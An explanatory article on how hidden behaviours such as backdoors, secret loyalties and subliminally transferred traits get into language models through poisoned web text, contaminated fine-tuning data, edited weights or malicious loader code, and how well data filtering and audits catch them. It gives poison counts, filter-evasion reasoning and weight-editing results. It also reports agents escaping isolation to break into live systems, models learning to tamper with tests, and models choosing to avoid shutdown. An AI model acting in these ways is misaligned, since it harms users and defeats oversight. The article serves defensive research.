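# Preventing hidden behaviours during training versus auditing the trained model afterwards

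## What a hidden behaviour is and how it gets into a model

A hidden behaviour is something that an AI model does under some conditions, that its developer did not intend or disclose, and that ordinary testing does not reveal. The models discussed here are large language models, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They learn to do this from examples, and what they learn is stored in billions of numbers called weights. A programmer can read the source code of ordinary software and work out what it will do, but nobody can yet do this with a model's weights. A model can therefore pass every test its developer thinks to run and still behave quite differently when a particular phrase or date appears in its input.

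A hidden behaviour can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, where the result might be a bad answer. An agent is a model connected to tools, so its output can be a command that runs on someone's computer, with access to that person's files and passwords.

Developers have two broad strategies against hidden behaviours. They can use training-time safeguards to try to keep the behaviours out, either by filtering the data or by training in a way that resists bad examples. Or they can search for hidden behaviours once training is finished, which is called a post-hoc audit. How well either strategy works depends a good deal on how the behaviour got in, which in turn depends on how people build and distribute models.

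### From web page to finished model

Training starts with a crawl, in which automated programs copy pages from the public web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a free archive of such copies, supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open collection of training data. The developer's software then extracts the text from each page, throws out pages that are too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language, and scores the rest for quality.

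Pretraining comes next. This first and largest stage of training adjusts the model's weights to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in the remaining text. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by training on people's preferences between answers. Developers of agents often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success.

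The developer then releases the model, either as an online service that returns only outputs or as a file of weights that anyone can download. People often compress downloaded weights, fine-tune them, merge them with other models and upload the result to public hubs such as Hugging Face. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) someone runs at home is often one of these derivatives rather than the original release.

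Training-time safeguards act on the first half of this path, and only the people training the model can use them. Data filtering happens between the crawl and pretraining, and again before post-training. Robust training methods can be used during either stage. Audits happen after training. The developer can run one before release, as can an outside auditor if the developer grants access, and anyone who downloads the model can examine the file they received. Auditors may have black-box access, which means they see only inputs and outputs, or white-box access, which also includes the weights and the internal activations, the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to an answer.

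Training-time safeguards, however good, cannot prevent a change made to the weights after the last training step.

### Backdoors, triggers and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. For example, a customer-service model might answer normally but reveal the previous customer's address whenever a message contains the words "blue heron". The trigger here is a phrase, but it can also be a circumstance, such as a date or the name of a folder on the user's machine.

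A poisoned document is a training example that someone wrote or altered to teach the model a hidden behaviour. In the "blue heron" example, it might be an otherwise ordinary forum post that presents reading out addresses as the normal response to that phrase.

A secret loyalty is a hidden behaviour that advances the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. Suppose a ministry uses a model to draft briefings, and the model gives sound advice on every subject except mining licences, where it favours one company, its principal. Because no single word triggers the bias, a loyalty of this kind is harder to identify than a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase.

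Nearly everything known about hidden behaviours comes from test models in which researchers implanted one to study it or to try out defences. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is how often the implanted behaviour appears when it is meant to.

### Poisoned web pages

For years, research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied only the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do this and estimated the cost. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public collections of captioned images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Earlier attacks on image models had often needed only 0.01% of the data.

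Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the checks they recommended, which confirm that downloaded data match what the maintainer first catalogued. These checks can't detect a page that was already poisoned when the maintainer catalogued it.

Language models train mostly on ordinary web text, and there the open question was whether planted text survives the cleaning. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text left in public comment sections. They broke the journey into stages and multiplied the probabilities:

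- 3.4% of the 181,857 crawled pages they scanned had a comment section.
- On those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text.
- Of these, 5.5% survived the rules on format, the language filter and the quality filter.

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13% of crawled pages. Wikipedia, the target in much of the earlier work, makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Crawled pages and corpus documents are only loosely comparable, but the comparison shows that comment sections are a route into training data on a meaningful scale. Advertisements are not, because their content never reaches the extracted text.

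The estimate has two limitations. Graf and colleagues simulated the planting on stored copies of pages instead of posting on live sites, so they may have overestimated how many sites would let an automated comment through. They also tested only one filtering pipeline. In that pipeline, 5.5% of planted comments survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of natural ones, a difference the researchers did not regard as significant. Quality filters remove bad writing, so a well-written poisoned document can pass through them.

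### How many poisoned documents it takes

Whether a fraction of a percent is a lot depends on how much poisoned data an attack requires. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to that time. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned samples required barely changes as models and their training sets grow. Researchers had previously expressed the requirement as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, which implied that large models were safer because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more of it.

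They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a training budget, so the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each of the resulting 24 set-ups with three random seeds, for 72 training runs in all.

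The backdoor was crude and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack did not work. The amount of clean text made little difference.

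The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the 600-million-parameter model. If the old assumption of 0.1% had been right, an attacker would have needed 260 million tokens to poison the largest model, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, which is more than 600 times the number actually required.

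An attacker could also supply enough poisoned text. Carlini and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, equal to about 0.27% of an earlier version of Dolma.

Larger models train on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets the dilution and keeps the number of poisoned examples needed constant. Their smaller experiments support the main finding. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family at its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished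 assistant, to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had minimal effect on the success rate.

Press coverage of the "250 documents" result tends to omit its limits. Gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can produce, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In the language-switching experiment, 1,700 or more further steps of clean training gradually weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three mixtures to compare, so they declined to say why. The gibberish backdoor needs somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and another backdoor could need a different number.

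Still, the finding changes what a data filter has to achieve. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it flags. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter has a recall of 90%, 250 get through.

### Larger models and subtler behaviours

Two studies from 2026 take up the questions that the gibberish experiment left open, and they point in different directions.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a far more dangerous behaviour: an agent that downloads and runs an attacker's script when it meets the trigger. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Every model then went through clean post-training, with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement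 learning. The agent made 32 attempts at each test prompt, and they counted a success if at least one attempt contained the malicious command. This measure is generous because it counts an attack that fails 31 times out of 32 as a success, but it is reasonable for an agent that many people use all day.

The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so the larger models retained more of it. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the success rate in the largest model was only 10.5%.

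The backdoor barely showed after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, and emerged only with supervised fine-tuning. An audit of the pretrained model alone would therefore have found little. Auditors also could not have detected the poisoning from a drop in general ability. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

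Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, using the weaker trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest model still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. The exact figure is unreliable, because this was a single run and a larger share of poison, 0.01%, gave only 0.8%. But 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiment. About the same amount of poison therefore had a far weaker effect when the behaviour was harder and had to last through post-training, so the 250 documents that were enough in the 2025 experiment can't be assumed to be enough for backdoors of this kind.

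The other study, by Graf and colleagues, used poisoned text to give models a milder behaviour, a preference for one brand over its rival with no trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a 0.1% dose of poisoned text raised the rate at which the model favoured the chosen brand from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean fine-tuning lowered the rate to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. In this study, fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

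So the triggered command persisted more in larger models, while the brand preference persisted less. The most likely explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data never contain the trigger, so they never correct the model's response to it, whereas they can correct a general preference throughout training. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Neither used models larger than 4 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion. Hu and colleagues expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this. They also leave open whether an attacker could make a behaviour that adapts to the situation as durable as one fixed command. For example, a coding agent might add a different subtle flaw to each program it writes.

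### Contaminated fine-tuning data

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and the data are closer to the behaviour that users will see. Hu and colleagues treat these data as private, curated and usually safe, but Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy them from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that the feasibility of such infiltration is less well studied than that of attacks through the web.

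People who fine-tune a downloaded model on a downloaded dataset are more plainly exposed, because they get both from strangers. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues describe this supply chain and warn that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Further safety training may not help, since Anthropic's 2024 study of "sleeper agents" found that backdoors put in by fine-tuning could survive it.

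Fine-tuning data can give a model a hidden behaviour without looking suspicious. In subliminal learning, a model picks up behavioural traits from data whose meaning is unrelated to those traits. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) treats subliminal learning as a close relative of its own attack.

### Edited weights, altered code and insiders

An attacker who can change a model's weights needs no data to add a backdoor. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside the network, is enough to put a backdoor in an agent's model without retraining it. They picked neurons that ordinarily do almost nothing. The AI coding agent Claude Code discovered the underlying weakness in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months testing it and building defences.

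Microsoft researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model then produced a chosen command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the recorded sessions without it. When the model wrote freely, it also produced the command in 0.14% of trigger-free sessions in one set-up. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that two larger models were less consistent, with success rates from 51% to 99.5% depending on the set-up. The command in these tests harmlessly printed a marker, and the rates measure how often a model wrote it, not how often a complete attack would succeed.

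*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Microsoft's announcement that the altered agent "passes all evaluations". However, the edited versions of one model scored slightly lower than the clean version on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks. With one attempt at each of 88 tasks, the clean version solved 41 (46.6%) and the edited versions 37 (42.1%). A gap of four tasks is unlikely to alarm anyone, especially someone with no clean copy to compare it with.

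This route complicates the choice between prevention and auditing more than any other. It involves no poisoned document, so a data filter has nothing to find. Training methods that resist poison do not help either, because the edit can come after training ends. According to The Hacker News, the edit could come from an insider, someone with a stolen account or access to the systems that build the model, or someone who publishes a modified version on a public hub. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

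The edits do leave traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues had two leading AI models each inspect 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited ones, for up to two hours per checkpoint and with no clean copy for reference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of the edited checkpoints and called none of them clean, but it gave no verdict on 99% of the unedited ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave verdicts more often. It correctly cleared 93.2% of the unedited checkpoints and caught 56.1% of the edited ones, but it wrongly cleared 41.2% of the edited ones.

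A purpose-built detector, which an AI agent helped build from statistics of individual neurons, did better. It flagged 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints, with a false-positive rate (the share of clean models that it wrongly flags) of 9.7%. These results are good for a first attempt, but all the edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, made with one family of methods. The false-positive rate would also be a problem at scale. If one model in a thousand on a hub had been tampered with, the detector would raise about a hundred false alarms for every edited model it caught.

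Comparing a model with its original weights is a stronger check, when those weights are available. These edits make large changes to a few weights, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which changes many weights slightly. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a statement by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection needs the unmodified original. Provenance, the record of where a model came from and who changed it, is therefore part of the defence. A downloader can compare a file with the official release, but if that release carries the edit, the two will match, and only the developer's checkpoints from before the tampering would reveal it.

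An insider is harder to defend against than an outsider with the same technical skill, because someone on the developer's staff may be able to add training data after the filter has run, weaken the filter, change the weights just before release, or alter the logs that would show any of this. Each safeguard protects against an insider only to the extent that the insider does not control it.

A hidden behaviour can also get into a model through the files that accompany the weights. Many models come with program code that the user's computer must run to load them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require this. They also cite a survey of five platforms that counted more than 45,000 repositories with such code and found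 no platform that isolates it from the rest of the user's machine. Their own experiments showed that malicious model code can make a model memorise secrets from the data its new owner uses to fine-tune it. The resulting model would be compromised even if the weights and the training data were both clean at the outset.

### Behaviours nobody intended

A hidden behaviour can arise without an attacker. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that "benign failures" in a model or in the process that builds it can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. For instance, a model rewarded for passing automated tests might learn to tamper with the tests, and do so only in the rare settings where it can.

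Agents have already acted on a large scale in ways their developer did not intend. Zeng and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during internal security tests with some safeguards switched off, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. The behaviour was noticed because it happened in a test and had visible victims. A similar fault would be much harder to notice if it arose only under conditions that no test reproduced.

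Here, unlike in a poisoning attack, there may be no bad document to remove, because the cause can be how the developer scored the model's work. Robust training methods designed for a limited number of poisoned examples do not help against a flaw in the scoring. An audit can still find the behaviour. The auditor cannot count on a fixed trigger or a telltale edit, but has the advantage that nobody has tried to hide the behaviour.

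### Which safeguard can see which route

For each route, the table shows who can act and which methods could detect or limit the behaviour. A "yes" means only that the method is applied where it could have an effect.

| Route | Developer | Outside auditor | Downloader | Data filtering | Robust training | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages | Filter, train robustly, audit | Audit, within the access granted | Audit the file | Yes, but recall must be very high | Yes, if the poison stays within the method's limit | Yes |
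| Contaminated fine-tuning data | Filter, train robustly, audit | Audit, within the access granted | Audit the file; filter any data they add | Often; not if the data look unrelated to the behaviour | Yes, if the poison stays within the method's limit | Yes |
| Insider at the developer | Restrict access, keep records, audit | Audit, best with training records | Audit the file | Only if the insider works through data and cannot bypass the filter | Only if the insider works through data and cannot change the training | Yes, if the insider cannot interfere |
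| Edited weights | Compare with saved checkpoints, scan | Scan; compare if given the original | Compare with the official release, scan | No | No | Yes, mainly with white-box access |
| Altered model code | Review and isolate the code | Review the code, if supplied | Review and isolate the code | No | No | Only if it covers the code or what the code taught the model |
| Behaviour nobody intended | Correct the training, audit | Audit, within the access granted | Test in their own setting | Only if the cause is in the data | Mostly not | Yes, with no planted trigger to look for |

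## Filtering the training data

A developer can try to filter out poisoned documents before training by running every document through a series of tests, starting with those that take the least compute, and dropping any document that fails one. The "blue heron" forum post about reading out customers' addresses is a useful test case because it is fluent and contains nothing that a list of forbidden words would catch.

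### A document's path through the filter

The first tests check where a document came from and when it appeared. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight. Developers can also compare dates, since text added to many old pages shortly before a crawl deserves a closer look. These checks take little effort, but a site's reputation is evidence only about what its owner wrote. A comment under a newspaper article, for example, appears on a trusted site even though its author is unknown. A forum post also passes unless the developer excludes forums altogether, which would discard a lot of useful text.

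Deduplication removes exact and near copies of text. Developers often do it for reasons other than preventing hidden behaviours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how one developer prepared its data, cites the risk that a model memorises repeated text. Deduplication stops an attacker who posts the same text 250 times, but not one who writes 250 versions of it. Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication to the pipeline in which they tested planted comments, but it made no difference to how many survived, probably because each comment was on a different page.

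A word-frequency test compares the dataset with a clean reference dataset of similar size. For each word w, the developer computes

ratio(w) = count of w in the suspect data ÷ count of w in the reference data

and drops documents that contain words with an unusually high ratio. In the version that *Phantom Transfer* describes, a word missing from the reference data counts as appearing once, which avoids division by zero, and the threshold is set at a false-positive rate of 5% on a separate clean dataset. The test works well against a trigger made of rare symbols. "Blue heron" is the name of a bird, so 250 more mentions would hardly change its ratio.

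A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to be poisoned. The developer picks a threshold and drops every document that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Labelled examples are difficult to produce because the developer needs some idea of what an attacker will write. A classifier trained only on gibberish backdoors has no basis for flagging a fluent post about addresses.

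A large language model can review documents without such examples, because the developer can describe the concern in a prompt. In the basic version in *Phantom Transfer*, the model reads 1,000 samples, lists any suspicious themes, and then removes every sample that matches one. This test has the best chance of stopping the forum post, since no honest business reads out its customers' addresses. But it is slow, so a developer with hundreds of millions of documents would probably use it only on those that a faster test had already flagged. The forum post would not be among them, because nothing in it would trigger a faster test.

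Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training, which can remove poisoned text as a side effect. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the less natural kinds, such as text meant to make a model produce gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims planted to change a model's beliefs.

### Outliers in representation space

The remaining test uses values from inside a neural network. As a network processes an example, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called a representation, and examples that the network treats alike end up with similar representations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned images tend to separate from clean ones in this space. Their filter for image classifiers has five steps:

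1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, such as "bird", collect the representations r₁, …, rₙ of the images with that label and subtract their average r̄ from each.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², its squared projection on that direction.
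5. Drop the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and retrain from scratch.

The method works because a backdoor strongly predicts the label, so the network amplifies it. When the representations of a group of examples all shift in the same direction, the variance in that direction increases, and v then points along it. When Tran and colleagues tried the same calculation on the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect.

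They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 5,000 training images per label, by adding images with a small mark and a wrong label. In their main tests with 250 poisoned images, the networks gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.8% of marked test images. One round of filtering left between 0 and 57 of the 250 poisoned images, and the retrained networks gave marked images the attacker's label at a rate within one percentage point of that of a network trained without poison. The filter left the most poison where the backdoor had been least effective, as expected if the filter relies on the network amplifying the signal.

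Web text is harder to filter because it has no labels to divide it by, the poison is a far smaller share of the data, and the developer must train a model before filtering and then train it again. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The proof requires a distance of about 11σ with 5% poison and about 2,500σ with 250 poisoned documents among 260 million. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the filter might work with a smaller gap, but the proof gives no practical assurance at that scale. Sorting documents by topic first would help. If all 250 fell into one group of 26,000, the required distance would drop to about 25σ.

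Text filters of this kind can avoid the first training run by taking representations from a ready-made model that turns sentences into vectors, as *Phantom Transfer* does. But the method worked on images because the trained model amplified the backdoor, and there is no reason to expect that from a model that never learned it.

### 250 poisoned documents among 260 million

Suppose a dataset holds 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. At 1,000 tokens per document, the dataset has about as much text as Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a gibberish backdoor. Suppose also that a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

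| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 250 | about 260 million |
| Dropped | about 237 | about 260,000 |
| Left in the data | about 13 | about 259.7 million |

This filter is useless for detecting attacks. Only about 0.09% of the documents it flags are poisoned, so someone checking them by hand would read roughly 1,100 for each poisoned one. It would also flag about 260,000 documents in a dataset with no poison, so the number of flagged documents can't be used to tell whether an attack has taken place.

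The same filter may be very good at preventing the attack. The developer can discard all the flagged documents without knowing which are poisoned, and would lose only 0.1% of the data. The 13 poisoned documents that remain are far fewer than the 100 that failed to produce a backdoor in the gibberish experiment. To get 250 documents past the filter, an attacker would have to place 250 ÷ 0.05 = 5,000 in the data. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempts to plant a comment end up in training data, so the attacker would need about 3.8 million attempts instead of about 190,000. They consider 100,000 to a million attempts feasible with automated tools, so the filter would push the attack beyond that range without making it impossible.

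This result depends on several assumptions. The figure of 250 is specific to the gibberish backdoor. Discarding 0.1% of the data does little harm only if the false positives are spread across many subjects. If most of them were reports on software security, for example, the model might learn much less about that subject.

The weakest assumption is that the filter misses each poisoned document independently, with a 5% chance. Documents from one attacker resemble one another, so the filter may catch or miss them together. A recall of 95%, averaged over many attacks, could mean that the filter catches 19 out of every 20 documents from each attacker, or that it catches everything from 19 attackers and nothing from the twentieth, who would then succeed with the original 250 documents. An attacker who can run the filter, or a public one like it, can keep rewriting the documents until they pass.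 Graf and colleagues assume that attackers have access to publicly released filtering tools, which seems safe to assume for any filter built from those tools.

### What filtering changes in a model

Experiments have shown that filtering pretraining data can change what a model learns, with little extra computation. In the largest of these experiments, however, the developers knew which subject they wanted to remove.

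In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their full pipeline first approves any document containing fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which covered about 92% of the pretraining documents. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples then checks the rest. According to EleutherAI's web summary of the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist has about 6,000 terms and the pipeline processed more than 400 million documents. Processing took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

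For pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. In a later stage of training, they compared the blocklist alone with the blocklist plus the classifier. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96% because it labelled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of the unwanted knowledge that did not list possible answers, and their general abilities did not noticeably decline. They still resisted relearning the knowledge after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been removed. Safeguards added after pretraining had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. However, the filtered models could still use the same information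 when it appeared in the prompt.

Later work supports the main finding, though the size of the effect varies widely. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the model's accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, and the model kept its useful abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a much larger effect from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. With token filtering, the largest model would have needed more than 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level on the unwanted subject as it would without filtering, compared with about 30 times with document filtering. Both token and document filtering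 worked better on larger models.

Hidden behaviours depend on what a model does as well as what it knows, and the evidence that filtering changes what a model does is more mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of higher-quality text. To remove discussion of AI from the filtered model's data, they used a blocklist, which flagged 9.30% of the web text. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them bad but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.

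Adding text had a bigger effect than removing it. When Tice and colleagues left the data unfiltered and added synthetic stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the tokens, the rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. The advantage remained after both models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added text chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without it. This result is encouraging for general conduct, but adding text offers little help against a backdoor, because a developer who does not know the trigger cannot write examples of the right response to it.

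O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is durable against precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its data, but not against broad tendencies such as toxicity, which can arise without any particular facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, finds the same pattern but notes that filtering has also been less durable for narrow scientific topics than for whole fields. A secret loyalty is closer to a broad tendency, while a backdoor with a fixed trigger resembles precise knowledge because the model has to learn one unusual association from a few documents. If the filter removes those documents, the model has nowhere else to learn it.

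Filtering may also work against secret loyalties. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyalty probably takes much more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, because the model has to learn who the principal is and what would serve that principal in many situations. A filter has more chances to catch some of the poisoned data when there is more of it, and much of that data would have to mention the principal. Nobody has yet measured how much data such a loyalty needs.

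None of these results shows how well a filter would find an unknown poison. O'Brien and colleagues could list the relevant terms, collect labelled examples and test the finished model on the subject they had removed. A developer looking for a backdoor of unknown content can do none of this, and may not find out that the filter failed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an example of ordinary practice. Its developer filtered for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, all known categories, and left more tailored detection of individual harms for the future.

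### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter that reads documents can miss a trait that they pass on to a model, because the text may show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues found such a case in 2025. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on what was left. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. This effect is called subliminal learning, and they showed that it also works through code and written reasoning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have since passed on backdoors in this way.

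The original experiments worked only when teacher and student started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

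In a simplified version of the argument, the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of this step with d is a positive multiple of dᵀJᵀJd, which equals ‖Jd‖² and so cannot be negative. The step can therefore move the student towards the teacher but never away, whether or not the input is related to the trait. If the two models had started from different weights, d would not be the difference between their weights, and the argument would fail.

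The theorem does not explain why a student picks up a recognisable trait instead of a meaningless change in its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the trait to a single steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers acquires nearly the same shift. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. Their account also fits the weak transfer between different models, since they represent the same concept in different directions.

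Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the signal in the data to a small number of "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different traits would have written different things. When they excluded these tokens from training, most of the transfer disappeared.

Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. The channel looks fragile on the evidence of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and vanished when every weight was trained. It also depended on the prompt. Before fine-tuning, one student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when it received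 the same standing instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when it received none.

Two other papers from the same year make subliminal learning harder to dismiss. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a stronger variant that persists even when every weight is trained. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reproduced the original effect under the same conditions in a small model, and also found that the teacher and student don't need to share a starting point. They measured how often a student's preference ended up stronger than that of every student in a comparison group, whose data came from an unbiased teacher. Among students with the same base model as the teacher, 97% passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Among students that differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% passed, with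 a median gain of 0.8 points. The 19% is well above chance, so transfer between models is real, though usually slight. Most of these experiments used models with 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between models often came after training so long that it had damaged the student's general language ability.

### Harmless facts that add up

Subliminal learning needs a teacher model, but an attacker can also write examples whose meaning is clear and which do harm only in combination. *Phantom Transfer* cites a December 2025 paper in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about Hitler, such as his fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless, and none was enough on its own to identify him. The model inferred that together they described Hitler and adopted the rest of his persona, including views that appeared nowhere in the data.

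The same paper introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model infers both the trigger and the behaviour instead of memorising them. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot, the opposite of those it was trained on. It could infer these goals because it already knew the films from pretraining.

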